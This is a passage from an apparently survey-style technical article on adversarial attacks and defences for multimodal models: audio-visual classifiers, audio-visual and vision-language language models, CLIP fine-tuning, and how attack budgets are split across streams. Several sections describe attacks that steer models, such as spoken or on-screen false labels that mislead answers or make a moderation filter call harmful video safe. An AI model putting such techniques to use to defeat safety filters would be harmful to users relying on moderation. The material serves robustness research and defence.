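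On Kinetics-Sounds, the fusion network's accuracy fell from 86.5 to 6.6 per cent when Li and colleagues attacked the video, but only to 85.6 when they attacked the sound. In Tian and Xu's experiment, attacking the sound reduced accuracy to 6.22 per cent. Li and colleagues' smaller attack may be part of the reason, but the more likely explanation is that their network, which processes moving video instead of a single frame, hardly used the sound on Kinetics-Sounds. They limited the overall size of the change to 0.1, while changing each of the 66,150 values in Tian and Xu's recordings by 0.12 gives an overall size of about 31. (The comparison is rough, because one network receives the raw waveform and the other a table of frequencies.) But the same small limit did substantial damage on AudioSet, where the sound matters more.

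Li and colleagues' defence, mix-up, trains on blends of two clips, mixing both streams and the labels in the same proportions. It chooses classes whose examples are closely packed but whose boundaries are irregular. On AudioSet, mix-up beat a fast version of adversarial training that uses weaker attacks. When Zhang and colleagues used ten-step attacks in training, the methods based on adversarial training did better than the methods without it, including mix-up. Li and colleagues tested mix-up only with both streams attacked, so its effect against an attack on one stream is unknown.

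### Lip-reading against noise

Speech recognition looks like a promising case for a second stream, because room noise doesn't change how the speaker's lips look. *Hearing Lips in Noise* (2023) reports that adding lip video clearly improves recognition, especially when the noise is loud relative to the voice. It also notes that lip movements alone don't contain enough information to determine the words, so most systems still depend mainly on sound.

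Those tests used noise that wasn't designed to mislead the recogniser. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (2025), a survey, describes attacks that hide voice commands inside speech or music. *SoundBreak* also reports attacks on Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser. Two attacks that distorted the sound heavily succeeded more than 97 per cent of the time, while those that distorted it least had low success rates. But Whisper has no video input, so these results don't show whether seeing the speaker's lips would have helped. The audio-visual experiments above give reason to doubt it, since an intact image did not protect those networks from attacks on the sound.

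### Language models that watch and listen

Audio-visual language models answer written questions about a clip. The strongest attack in *SoundBreak* changed 96 per cent of the answers from one such model, VideoLLaMA2, by adding the same disturbance to the soundtrack of every clip.

The attacks' success depended on what they targeted and on the type of clip. An attack designed only to make the right answer less likely changed 10 per cent of the correct answers, while one that distorted the sound encoder's output changed 89 per cent. The strongest attack changed only 14 per cent of correct answers about musical performances, because the attacker had prepared it on other kinds of clip.

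*SoundBreak* reports a signal-to-noise ratio of −6.23 decibels for its strongest attack, which means the disturbance had about four times the power of the original sound. Even the encoder attack's disturbance had about 1.5 times the power of the original sound. The paper describes some of its attacks as having low perceptual distortion, based on a measure that compares pictures of the sound's frequencies, but a listener would probably notice them.

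An attacker may not need to compute a perturbation. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026) played a synthetic voice repeating a wrong answer over the soundtrack. The questions come from WorldSense, a benchmark about everyday videos. The first pair of columns below gives accuracy, and the second gives how often the model chose the attacker's answer.

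| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Attacker's answer, clean | Attacker's answer, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 48.71 | 24.10 | 17.67 | 60.57 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.27 | 37.22 | 9.53 | 43.41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 67.13 | 51.74 | 10.03 | 32.18 |
| PandaGPT | 29.48 | 29.40 | 25.27 | 25.75 |

Random noise and unrelated speech had almost no effect, so the damage comes from the content of the speech. Chen and Ghadiyaram attribute PandaGPT's apparent robustness to its poor understanding of speech.

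On a second benchmark, MMA-Bench, the voice named a wrong object and the question was about what the video showed. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's accuracy barely changed, from 97.11 to 96.96 per cent, while Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's fell from 76.68 to 63.83. A strong model can therefore ignore a false spoken label when the picture is clear. WorldSense is harder, and its questions can depend on both streams. The voice also recited one of the answer options, which may have contributed to the larger effect on WorldSense.

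The attack on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was much stronger when the spoken false label also appeared as on-screen text. On questions about the picture, the model gave the attacker's answer 24 per cent of the time with speech alone, 50 per cent with text alone and 83 per cent with both. When the speech and text named different wrong objects, neither answer was as common as the attacker's answer when they agreed. For the two newest Gemini models, adding speech to the text strengthened the attack on questions about sound but not on questions about the picture.

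Quiet speech was less effective. At the lowest volume tested, listeners failed to notice the added voice in 77 per cent of ratings, but the rate of attacker-chosen answers rose only from 18.3 to 21.9 per cent. At the default volume, the rate reached 54.7 per cent, but listeners always noticed the voice. An automatic system, however, may have no listener to notice it. When the voice called a harmful video safe, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's detection rate on one moderation benchmark fell from 26 to 8 per cent.

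Chen and Ghadiyaram also tried a form of adversarial training, using low-rank adapters to fine-tune Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to name the original sound in clips with misleading speech added. On WorldSense, this cut the rate of attacker-chosen answers from 60.6 to 52.0 per cent and hardly changed clean accuracy. Fine-tuning on clean clips alone reduced the rate to 58.3 per cent, and telling the model to ignore instructions in the video reduced it to 58.8. Even after training on attacked clips, the model gave the attacker's answer nearly twice as often as the right one.

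## Whether clean text protects image–text models from attacks on the image

Text seems a safer companion for an image than sound, because nobody can change a word by an amount too small to notice. An attacker may therefore alter only the image and leave the text clean. Whether the clean text then protects the answer depends on its role, and image–text models use text in three main ways:

- Text as evidence describes the same item as the image. A recipe beside a photograph of a meal may be enough to identify the dish even if the photograph is useless.
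- Text as a question, such as "What colour is the bus?", directs the model to part of the image but contains nothing about the answer.
- Text as labels gives the model a list to choose from, such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog". The list is the same for every image.

Clean text lets the model answer without relying on the image only if the text contains evidence for the answer. If the text is just a question or a list of labels, the leave-out baseline is a model that guesses without seeing the image.

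### Text as evidence

Clean text helps more when it reveals more about the correct answer. In Reza and colleagues' experiments with Food-101, the text alone identified the dish 85 per cent of the time, so a model that detected that a photograph had been altered could ignore it and still do well. Text alone is less reliable for classifying memes. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) gives the example of "Love the way you smell today", which is a compliment beside most pictures but an insult beside a skunk. The Hateful Memes data set deliberately includes harmless memes that differ from a hateful one only in the image or only in the words. When two memes have the same words and only one is hateful, a text-only model has to give both the same answer, so it gets exactly one right.

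Evtimov, Howes and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions*, attacked six classifiers trained on this data set. In the three whose image encoder was trained together with the rest of the network, PGD attacks on the image alone, limited to a tenth of the full range, changed 98 per cent of previously correct answers. Random noise of the same size changed only 5 to 8 per cent.

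The classifiers were right about 60 per cent of the time on clean memes. Assuming the attack corrected none of their mistakes, they were right on about 1 per cent of all memes under attack. Evtimov and colleagues give no text-only score, but any text-only model would beat 1 per cent, since even random guessing is right half the time. The classifiers therefore fail the leave-out comparison by a wide margin.

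The other three classifiers use a public object detector as a fixed image encoder. Attacks with full access changed only 24 per cent of their correct answers, but Evtimov and colleagues treat this figure as a lower bound because they couldn't follow the gradient through the whole detector. An attacker who knew only the public detector changed 45 per cent by moving a meme's image features towards those of a meme with the same words and the opposite label. If this attack succeeds completely, the classifier receives the features of a harmless picture that suits the words, so the clean text doesn't reveal the attack.

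Text attacks, which swapped characters or added typing errors, changed at most 25 to 30 per cent of correct answers. Evtimov and colleagues describe these classifiers as heavily dependent on text, but clean text did not protect them from attacks on the image, because a large enough shift in the image score can still outweigh the text. An image gives the attacker many thousands of values to adjust, while only a few characters of a short caption can change before people can no longer read it, so the comparison doesn't prove that images are inherently the weaker stream.

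The same pattern appeared in fake-news detection. *Is Multi-Modal Necessarily Better?* (2022) tested five detectors that classify Twitter and Weibo posts using both text and picture. FGSM attacks on the pictures reduced the accuracy of all five to about 30 per cent, again below random guessing, while attacks on the text reduced it by less than 10 points. Att-RNN, the oldest of the five and slightly the least accurate on clean posts, was the most robust. The paper attributes this to an attention mechanism that links the words to the picture.

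A further test showed that these detectors had learned to make little use of the text, so even very informative text can't protect them. When the researchers swapped pictures between real and fake posts about the same event, one detector's accuracy on fake posts fell to 6.44 per cent. Swapping the text made little difference.

Resizing the altered pictures before testing restored more than 30 points of accuracy, but the attacker hadn't designed the alterations to survive resizing. The study used adversarial training only against attacks on the text. Both studies show that ordinary training isn't enough to make clean text protect a classifier, but neither shows how well a classifier trained on altered images could use that text as evidence.

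### Text as a question

A vision-language model answers written questions about an image. An image encoder, E, turns the picture into features, and a language model, L, uses these features and the question to write the answer:

answer = L(E(image), question)

The language model receives information about the picture only through the image encoder E. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a tank until its features match those of an ambulance. The language model then receives the same input as it would for a real ambulance, and the question "What vehicle is this?" doesn't reveal the change because it fits both vehicles. A more capable language model would have no additional information. It could fall back on general knowledge, such as that ripe bananas are usually yellow, but this helps only when the picture shows what people would expect.

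Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked only the image encoder, which contains between 1.6 and 18 per cent of the parameters in the four open models they tested. In one set of attacks they tried to spoil the model's description of an image, and in another they tried to make the model describe a different image, chosen at random. These are the success rates in per cent with a limit of 0.05 on the change to each value, where the full range is 1:

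| Model | Description spoiled | Description matches the chosen image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7 | 9.2 |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8 | 41.2 |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8 | 26.4 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0 | 2.0 |

Raising the limit to 0.20 increased Qwen's figure in the last column to 25.0 per cent but barely changed Phi's. An attacker can thus make these models give some wrong answer far more easily than a particular one. Spoiling the description may be enough when the attacker only needs the system, such as a moderation filter, to miss a danger.

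Zini and colleagues used a small language model to check whether two one-sentence descriptions had the same meaning. They don't report how often it labeled two descriptions of the same unaltered picture as different, so some of the "spoiled" descriptions may be false alarms. The rates for matching a chosen image are more reliable in this respect, because descriptions of two random pictures would rarely agree by chance. The limit on changes to the image was also fairly generous, at more than six times the 2/255 that many studies use.

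Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, found much less damage when they ran PGD on images from VQA-v2, a standard set of questions about photographs. They used 500 questions and left the wording unchanged. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Limit | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4 | 42.8 |
| 2/255 | 80.4 | 36.2 |
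| 8/255 | 79.0 | 33.0 |
| 16/255 | 76.8 | 36.2 |
| 128/255 | 67.4 | 37.4 |
| 255/255 | 51.4 | 31.4 |

With a limit of 255/255, the attacker can replace the photograph with any picture, yet LLaVA still answered more than half the questions correctly. A model can guess some answers from the question alone, especially yes-or-no answers. The scoring was also lenient, accepting any answer that contained, or formed part of, one of the answers people had given. But an attacker with this much freedom could show a picture for which the right answer is different, so the attack's search must have fallen far short of the worst case.

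*PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) supports this with another test of LLaVA-1.5-13B on VQA-v2, in which a PGD attack at 2/255 also lowered the model's accuracy, from 88.6 to 59.3 per cent. The samples and scoring may differ, but the clean scores are almost the same, so most of the 21-point gap between the two studies under attack probably comes from the strength of the attacks, as Fox and colleagues used only five steps at this limit.

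Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama 3.2 Vision was less affected than LLaVA, particularly by large changes. This is hard to interpret because Llama 3.2 Vision had a low clean score, and a model with fewer right answers has fewer to lose. At 2/255, it lost 15 per cent of its correct answers and LLaVA lost 8 per cent, which reverses the ranking. Its clean score was 42.8 per cent, whereas Meta reports 75.2 per cent on the full benchmark. Fox and colleagues think their lower score is mainly due to details of their set-up, such as the format of the prompt.

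Earlier work gives more direct evidence that a stronger language model doesn't solve the problem. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked several open models with PGD in 2024 and found that neither a larger language model nor a higher image resolution made them more robust, according to Fox and colleagues. Adding instructions or context to the prompt helped slightly in some cases. In Meta's own test of Llama Guard Vision, a filter that checks users' pictures and messages for harmful content, altering the images with a limit of 8/255 raised the share of harmful content the filter misclassified from 21 to 70 per cent.

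### Text as labels, and as a training signal

CLIP is a model that places images and text in a shared space of features. It has one encoder for images, E, and one for text, T. To classify a photograph, it compares the image's features with those of every candidate label and picks the closest:

choose the label c with the largest cos(E(image), T(c))

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of features point in the same direction. The label features are the same whether the photograph shows a cat or a dog, so they can't correct a mistake in the image features. *A Unified Understanding of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) therefore attacks only the image in this task and reports that CLIP was "already incapacitated" without any attack on the text.

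But text can help during training. Adversarial fine-tuning takes a finished CLIP model and continues to train its image encoder on altered images, usually for only a few passes through the data. The aim is to make the encoder robust on new tasks as well as the one used for training. Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, compare three ways to do this. Each method uses a single loss for both the attack and the training:

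- TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses class labels. Its loss is −log(probability of the correct label), where each label's probability is proportional to exp(cos(E(x + δ), T(label))).
- FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses no text. Its loss is ‖E(x + δ) − E₀(x)‖², the squared distance between the altered image's features and those that the original encoder, E₀, gives the clean image.
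- QT-AFT, the method that Waseda and colleagues propose, adds captions to FARE. Its loss is the FARE loss plus 10 times a caption loss, which is low when the altered image is closer to its own caption than to the captions of other images in the batch.

Another model wrote the captions, which are about 50 words long and describe the whole scene. A caption for a picture of a dog might mention the dog's colour, the ball in its mouth and the grass. TeCoA trains the encoder on labels such as "a photo of a dog", which cover only the main object, so the encoder mainly learns to protect features that separate one class from another.

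Waseda and colleagues measured how each attack changes an image's similarity to its label and to its caption. On clean images, the average similarity was 0.285 to the label and 0.313 to the caption. The TeCoA attack reduced these to 0.120 and 0.203, so it damaged the link to the caption much less than the link to the label. The QT-AFT attack reduced them to 0.171 and 0.091. An encoder trained against the QT-AFT attack therefore has to protect more of what the picture contains.

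All the encoders in the next table trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Waseda and colleagues then tested them on ImageNet and 16 other data sets, using AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, with a limit of 4/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Training | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Other data, clean | Other data, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
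| TeCoA | 63.3 | 32.8 | 43.3 | 21.8 |
| FARE | 50.6 | 20.0 | 50.3 | 22.4 |
| FARE plus class labels | 58.0 | 26.9 | 49.7 | 23.3 |
| QT-AFT | 51.9 | 19.6 | 51.6 | 25.8 |

TeCoA does best on the data it trained on and worst on the other data sets, which fits the idea that it overfits to ImageNet's labels. Captions give the best results on the other data sets, though the improvement is modest. Even with QT-AFT, the attack halves accuracy on those data sets.

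Changing the wording of the captions had fairly little effect on average accuracy under attack. With only the nouns, accuracy was 25.6 per cent, almost the same as with the full captions. It was 24.3 per cent without adjectives and adverbs, 24.0 with the words in random order and 23.2 without nouns. On a set of textures, where labels are words like "striped", removing the nouns raised accuracy from 14.6 to 20.8 per cent. Captions from a smaller model, which tended to be shorter, gave an average of 24.7 per cent. Some of these differences may come from chance variation between training runs.

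With a larger CLIP encoder, QT-AFT lost its advantage under attack. It had the best clean accuracy on 12 new data sets, at 57.2 per cent compared with 54.5 for FARE, but scored 24.7 under attack to FARE's 25.5. Most of this reversal comes from one data set, PCAM, where the task is to decide whether a tissue sample contains cancer. FARE scores 48.0 per cent there with or without an attack, which suggests that it classifies almost every image the same way. Without PCAM, QT-AFT leads under attack by 0.8 points with the larger encoder and 3.9 with the smaller one, so captions still help the larger encoder, but less.

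In all these methods, the captions help to shape the image encoder only during training. The finished model doesn't receive a caption for a new photograph, so it can't use one to counteract altered image features. Because the protection is in the encoder, other models can use it. LLaVA takes its image encoder from CLIP, and Xu and colleagues tested versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B with encoders from TeCoA and FARE. On VQA-v2, accuracy under PGD rose from 44.5 per cent to 68.9 with TeCoA and 70.3 with FARE. Clean accuracy fell from 86.2 per cent to 78.7 with TeCoA and 82.8 with FARE.

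### Asking about the same image in several ways

Xu and colleagues propose a defence that needs no training and leaves the image alone. PDA, which stands for paraphrase, decomposition and aggregation, changes the question instead:

1. A separate language model, GPT-4.1-mini, rewrites the question in five ways without seeing the image.
2. It splits each version into three simpler questions about single facts, such as whether an object is present or what colour it is.
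3. The vision-language model answers all 15 questions about the same image.
4. GPT-4.1-mini combines each group of three answers into one, and the final answer is a majority vote of the five.

In one example, an attack makes LLaVA choose "jeans" when the main object in a picture is a T-shirt. PDA uses questions about the type of garment and where it appears, and the vote goes to "T-shirt". The next table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's percentage accuracy under ordinary PGD with a limit of 2/255. ImageNet-D contains computer-generated pictures of objects, often in unusual surroundings.

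| Defence | VQA-v2, clean | VQA-v2, attacked | ImageNet-D, clean | ImageNet-D, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | 44.5 | 62.5 | 24.8 |
| TeCoA | 78.7 | 68.9 | 61.3 | 56.9 |
| FARE | 82.8 | 70.3 | 64.0 | 51.1 |
| PDA | 87.1 | 75.4 | 75.8 | 57.0 |

PDA improved accuracy under attack by more than 30 points on both tasks without reducing clean accuracy, but it was not always the best defence. With the 13B version of LLaVA, it scored 56.6 on attacked images from ImageNet-D, while TeCoA scored 61.1 and FARE 62.5. PDA also helped some other models less. Ovis2 scored 88.0 per cent on attacked VQA-v2 images with no defence, and three lighter versions of PDA changed that score by less than 2 points in either direction.

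The main drawback is that the method slows the model down. On the 13B model, an answer took 15.5 seconds with the full method and 4.5 seconds without it. The lightest version took 5.5 seconds because it skips the splitting step and only takes a vote over five rewordings. In a separate comparison on LLaVA-1.5-7B, this version raised VQA-v2 accuracy under attack from 47.2 to 58.4 per cent.

PDA also works with commercial models, since it needs only their answers. Xu and colleagues used LLaVA to alter images, then gave them to GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. PDA raised accuracy by 6 to 10 points on VQA-v2 and by 5 to 9 on ImageNet-D. But they don't report these models' accuracy on clean images, so it's unclear how much the transferred attack lowered it. On ImageNet-D, PDA raised LLaVA's accuracy on clean images by 13 points, so the gains there may have little to do with the attack.

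The ordinary PGD attack didn't take PDA into account. Xu and colleagues therefore also tested adaptive attacks, which look for a single image change that works on average over many rewordings, many ways of splitting the question, or both. These are the accuracies with PDA in place:

| Attack | VQA-v2 | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 75 | 57 |
| Averaged over rewordings | 72 | 53 |
| Averaged over splits | 70 | 55 |
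| Averaged over both | 74 | 54 |

PDA clearly withstands these attacks, but much stronger ones may be possible. The attack that averages over both steps matches the real defence most closely, yet it is the weakest of the three on VQA-v2. Outsiders also can't compute GPT-4.1-mini's gradients, so they can't attack the whole defence using exact gradients.

PDA also compares less favourably with TeCoA and FARE than it appears to. TeCoA and FARE add no extra step at inference, so ordinary PGD already attacks the complete defended model. It is fairer to compare their PGD scores with PDA's score under the most damaging adaptive attack, which is 70 per cent on VQA-v2, level with FARE, and 53 per cent on ImageNet-D, between FARE's 51 and TeCoA's 57.

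Fifteen answers don't provide much more evidence than one, because LLaVA's image encoder doesn't use the question, so all 15 depend on the same altered features. When Xu and colleagues sampled several answers to the original question and took a vote, accuracy under attack on VQA-v2 rose only from 45 to 49 per cent.

Voting alone can't explain PDA's gain. If each of the five combined answers independently had a 44.5 per cent chance of being right, the same as the undefended model's answer, at least three would be right only about 40 per cent of the time. The new questions must therefore be easier for the attacked model to answer than the original. This is probably because the attacker chose the image change to spoil the answer to one wording, and it has less effect on questions that differ enough from that one. Small changes in wording don't seem to be enough, since an earlier method that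 votes over ten paraphrases raised accuracy only from 44.5 to 45.2 per cent.

Small changes to the image also undid much of this attack. On VQA-v2, compressing the altered picture as a JPEG file raised accuracy from 45 to 68 per cent, and random changes like those used to augment training data raised it to 70. On ImageNet-D, random changes alone gave 55 per cent accuracy, close to PDA's 57. The attack was evidently fragile, so PDA may succeed partly by disrupting it rather than by cross-checking facts about the picture.

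An attack on the encoder's features, like the one Zini and colleagues used, would be a harder test because it isn't tuned to any question. Xu and colleagues tried attacks computed on other encoders, but these did little damage even without PDA, leaving LLaVA's accuracy on VQA-v2 at 75 to 79 per cent. If an attack on LLaVA's own encoder made a tank's features match an ambulance's, the model would probably answer the simpler questions consistently too, reporting a siren, no gun and no tracks. The vote would then confirm the ambulance.

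## How the attack is divided between streams

An attacker who can alter a picture can often alter the accompanying text or sound too, and must then choose how much to change each. Researchers set different rules for this choice, and a defence that looks strong under one may look weak under another.

### Three sets of allowed changes

Suppose a car detector has a full limit of ε₁ for changes to the camera image and ε₂ for changes to the lidar. Write a for the size of the camera change as a share of its limit, ‖δ₁‖/ε₁, and b for the same share in the lidar. The three kinds of attacker may then use these changes:

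- Single-source: a ≤ 1 and b = 0, or a = 0 and b ≤ 1
- Budget-split: a + b ≤ 1
- All-source: a ≤ 1 and b ≤ 1

On a graph of a against b, the single-source changes lie on two lines along the axes, the budget-split changes fill the triangle between those lines, and the all-source changes fill a square that contains the triangle. Each set contains the one before it, so worst-case accuracy can only stay the same or fall from single-source to budget-split to all-source attacks. A square with sides half as long fits inside the triangle, so a budget-split attacker can do at least as much damage as an all-source attacker with half of each limit.

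Being able to divide the attack between streams doesn't always help the attacker. In Kim and Ghosh's linear classifier with evenly split weights, a full attack does damage of 3 through the camera and 5 through the lidar. If a fraction a of the budget goes to the camera and the remaining fraction b goes to the lidar, the damage is 3a + 5b, which is highest when the whole budget goes to the lidar. The budget-split attacker therefore does damage of 5, the same as the best single-source attacker, while the all-source attacker, which attacks both streams in full, does 8.

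Dividing an attack between streams does more damage than concentrating it on one when small changes do most of the harm. Suppose changes of size a and b to the two streams cause damage of 4√a and 4√b, and a + b is limited to 1. Attacking only one stream would cause damage of 4, while an even split would cause about 5.7. Full attacks on both streams would cause 8, but they would exceed the limit.

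A real network behaved more like this second example. *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning* reports attacks on MFNet, which labels each pixel of a street scene using a colour image and a thermal image. The score compares predicted and true regions, dividing their overlap by the area that either covers and averaging over nine classes. It is about 0.38 without an attack. The table gives the lower of the FGSM and PGD scores, with limits on the 0 to 255 scale:

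| Limit in each attacked stream | Colour attacked | Thermal attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.158 | 0.206 | 0.127 |
| 20 | 0.139 | 0.147 | 0.104 |
| 40 | 0.108 | 0.125 | 0.103 |

With a total allowance of 20, an attack on the colour image alone left a score of 0.139, while an even split of 10 on each image left 0.127. The even split was also slightly more damaging with a total of 40, where 20 on each image left 0.104 and 40 on the colour image left 0.108. No division of a total of 20 can put more than 20 on either image, so the most damaging division should leave a score between 0.104 and 0.127.

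These figures are approximate because the searches missed stronger attacks. For example, with a limit of 10 on the colour image, PGD reduced the score to 0.199, but the simpler FGSM reduced it further, to 0.158. At the largest limit, the division of the attack between streams hardly mattered, probably because scores were already low. A network that labelled every pixel as background could score up to 0.111.

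### Pixels, metres and words

An all-source attack needs no common unit, because each stream has its own limit. For example, *A Two-Stage Globally-Diverse Adversarial Attack for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2026) limits both the change to each pixel and the number of words replaced. A budget-split attack divides a single limit between streams, so it does need a common unit, and nobody knows how much pixel change is equivalent to replacing a word or shifting a lidar point by 10 centimetres.

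Which stream counts as weaker still depends on the limits the engineer chooses, even when each change is measured as a share of its own limit, as above. If the engineer doubles the camera's limit in the linear example, the damage from attacking it rises from 3 to 6 and the camera becomes the weaker stream, although the network hasn't changed.

The MFNet study set the same limit on changes to the visible-light and thermal images, which is convenient because both use a scale of 0 to 255. But changing brightness by 20 levels may take an attacker a very different amount of effort from changing heat by 20 levels. Other researchers measure changes relative to the size of the network's features, or count how many parts of the input change.

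### VARMAT and the weakest stream

VARMAT, the training method with a heavier penalty for easily attacked streams, uses relative feature size. Zhang and colleagues skip the raw inputs and alter the features of each stream. For stream m, with features xₘ, the limit is

‖δₘ‖ ≤ wₘ × λ‖xₘ‖

where λ sets the overall strength of the attack and the shares wₘ add up to 1. This is a budget-split attack, with a change of 10 per cent in the sound features costing as much as a change of 10 per cent in the text features.

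To decide where to spend the total, Zhang and colleagues estimate how fast the loss rises. For a small change in the most harmful direction, the rise is the length of the gradient multiplied by the size of the change. Adding this up over the streams gives

rise in loss ≈ λ × Σ wₘ × (‖gradientₘ‖ × ‖xₘ‖)

The part in brackets is the stream's vulnerability. It is high if the loss is sensitive to the stream's features, or if those features are large, because the attacker is then allowed to change them more.

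By this estimate, the best attack targets only the most vulnerable stream. Zhang and colleagues instead divide the attack among all the streams. They rescale the vulnerabilities to add up to 1, then set each share in proportion to exp(vulnerability/T), where a lower T concentrates the attack more. With T = 0.5, the value used in their tests, three streams with vulnerabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 get shares of 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19. With λ set to 1, the estimated rise in loss is 0.42, compared with 0.33 for equal shares and 0.60 for an attack on the most vulnerable stream alone. If one of the three streams had all the vulnerability, it would still get only 79 per cent of the attack.

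The training method adds a penalty to ordinary adversarial training:

total loss = (loss on attacked features) + β × Σ‖gradientₘ‖

Streams with steep gradients contribute most to the penalty, so training reduces their gradients most. Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty with four fast, single-step adversarial training methods. FGSM-RS starts from a random change to the input, and the other three use information from earlier rounds of training.

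The next table shows results on CMU-MOSEI, a set of filmed opinions with video, sound and text. The network had no defence and was right 77.9 per cent of the time without an attack. Each score is the percentage of examples it got right both before and after ten steps of PGD with λ = 0.5. "Equal" means the attack was divided equally between the streams, and "weighted" means it was divided according to their vulnerability.

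| Training | Equal | Weighted | Equal, with VARMAT | Weighted, with VARMAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | – |
| FGSM-RS | 55.8 | 55.1 | 68.5 | 64.9 |
| FGSM-EP | 63.8 | 58.9 | 68.6 | 65.0 |
| FGSM-MEP | 63.8 | 58.7 | 67.5 | 64.2 |
| FGSM-PCO | 61.7 | 53.6 | 65.6 | 58.2 |

Weighting the attack lowered the scores of the adversarially trained networks by up to 8 points, so a test with equal shares would have overstated their robustness. VARMAT improved every score but didn't make the streams equally hard to attack. Weighting still lowered the scores of networks trained with VARMAT by 3 to 7 points, and with FGSM-RS the drop grew from 0.6 to 3.6 points.

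Zhang and colleagues report gains of up to 12.73, 22.21 and 11.19 percentage points on their three data sets, across several training methods and attacks. On CMU-MOSEI, the best network with VARMAT beat the best one without it by 6 points under the weighted PGD attack.

On UR-FUNNY, where the network judges whether a speaker is being funny, the score rose from 35.8 to 58.0. There are only two answers, so if they are equally common, a network that always gave the same answer would score 50. On AVMNIST, which pairs pictures and recordings of digits, the largest gain was from 1.6 to 12.7 under a single-step attack. The same network scored 8.5 under weighted PGD, below the 10 expected from guessing randomly among ten digits.

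The comparison probably favours VARMAT, because all the networks were trained on attacks with λ = 0.01 and then tested on attacks up to 50 times as large. Training the ordinary methods on larger attacks, or on several PGD steps, would be a harder test of VARMAT.

Training on the weighted attack itself lowered the score from 55.8 to 35.5 with FGSM-RS and from 63.8 to 17.5 with FGSM-EP. Zhang and colleagues had expected the changing shares to conflict with methods that reuse earlier attacks, but that conflict doesn't obviously explain the drop with FGSM-RS. For three of the four methods, attacking only the video, the most vulnerable stream, was also worse than attacking all three streams equally. As with camera–lidar detectors, knowing which stream is weakest doesn't mean that training should attack only that stream.

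### From features to real inputs

A feature-space attack makes streams easy to compare, but it may allow feature changes that no real video or sentence could cause. It can also miss real attacks, since a tiny change to a picture may move the encoder's features far beyond the attack's limit. A score from such an attack is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on robustness to altered inputs.

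In an extra experiment, Zhang and colleagues applied the same kind of limit to the inputs, with λ = 0.1. The VARMAT networks based on FGSM-RS and FGSM-EP scored 9.6 and 50.0 under this input attack, although their scores in feature space were almost identical, at 68.5 and 68.6. The input scores may be too low because the attack could push inputs outside their natural range, but the ranking of defences depends on where the attack enters the network.

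The experiment mainly compared two penalties, VARMAT's, which uses the gradient alone, and one on the full vulnerability, gradient times feature size. Penalising the full vulnerability gave even better scores in feature space, up to 75.8. But training can lower this product by shrinking the features, which also shrinks the changes the attacker may make. Under the input attack, FGSM-PCO scored 2.8 with this penalty and 53.7 with VARMAT's. The gradient-only penalty can also fall without the network becoming harder to attack. Doubling the features and halving the next layer's weights halves the gradient but leaves the network just as vulnerable under a relative limit. Zhang and colleagues don't report how the ordinary training methods did under the input attack, so it's unknown whether VARMAT improves on them there.

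### Removing points until the answer changes

Vishwamitra, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Measuring Robustness of Multimodal Learning*, avoid the problem of units by counting. Their framework, MUROAN, includes a "decoupling attack" that removes parts of the input to break the link between picture and text. It doesn't fix a total in advance, but looks for the smallest number of removals that changes the answer:

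1. Remove each point of the input in turn and check whether the fused features change. Keep the points that change them.
2. List combinations of these points, starting with the smallest.
3. Remove combinations until the model gives a different answer, or give up after 500 rounds.

A removed point counts the same whichever stream it comes from. In some examples, the smallest successful change was in the picture alone, in others it was in the text alone, and some needed changes to both. Testing only one stream would have missed the smallest successful change in the examples that needed both.

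| Model and task | Attack succeeded | Average share of points removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, questions about pictures | 100% | 1.16% |
| Late fusion, hateful memes | 97.25% | 16.93% |
| MMBT, hateful memes | 83.33% | 5.73% |

The main result is in the first row. If the points were pixels in a 224 by 224 image, 1.16 per cent would be about 580 of them, or a 24 by 24 square. Vishwamitra and colleagues contrast this with a standard image attack that changed 94 per cent of the points and succeeded less often, 79.77 per cent of the time. But that attack makes many small changes, while theirs removes a few points completely, so comparing the number of points changed favours theirs.

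Removal can also change the right answer. In one example the attacked model answers "nothing", which could be correct if the attack has hidden the object the question asks about. A hateful meme may stop being hateful without its key word. Vishwamitra and colleagues don't report asking people to check the altered examples.

It is also doubtful that the attack specifically targets the link between streams. The models compute their answer from the fused features, so any removal that changes the answer must also change those features. The method would therefore select a point that contains important evidence, even if that evidence had nothing to do with the other stream.

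Vishwamitra and colleagues conclude that traditional adversarial training isn't enough to stop the attack. They generated 247 attacked memes, added them to the original training data and retrained MMBT from scratch. The retrained model classified nearly all of the 247 correctly but remained vulnerable to new attacks, though the paper doesn't report how often these succeeded. The model seems to have memorised the attacked memes, and the result is weak evidence against Mądry and colleagues' form of adversarial training, which keeps generating new attacks.

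### Changing a picture and its caption together

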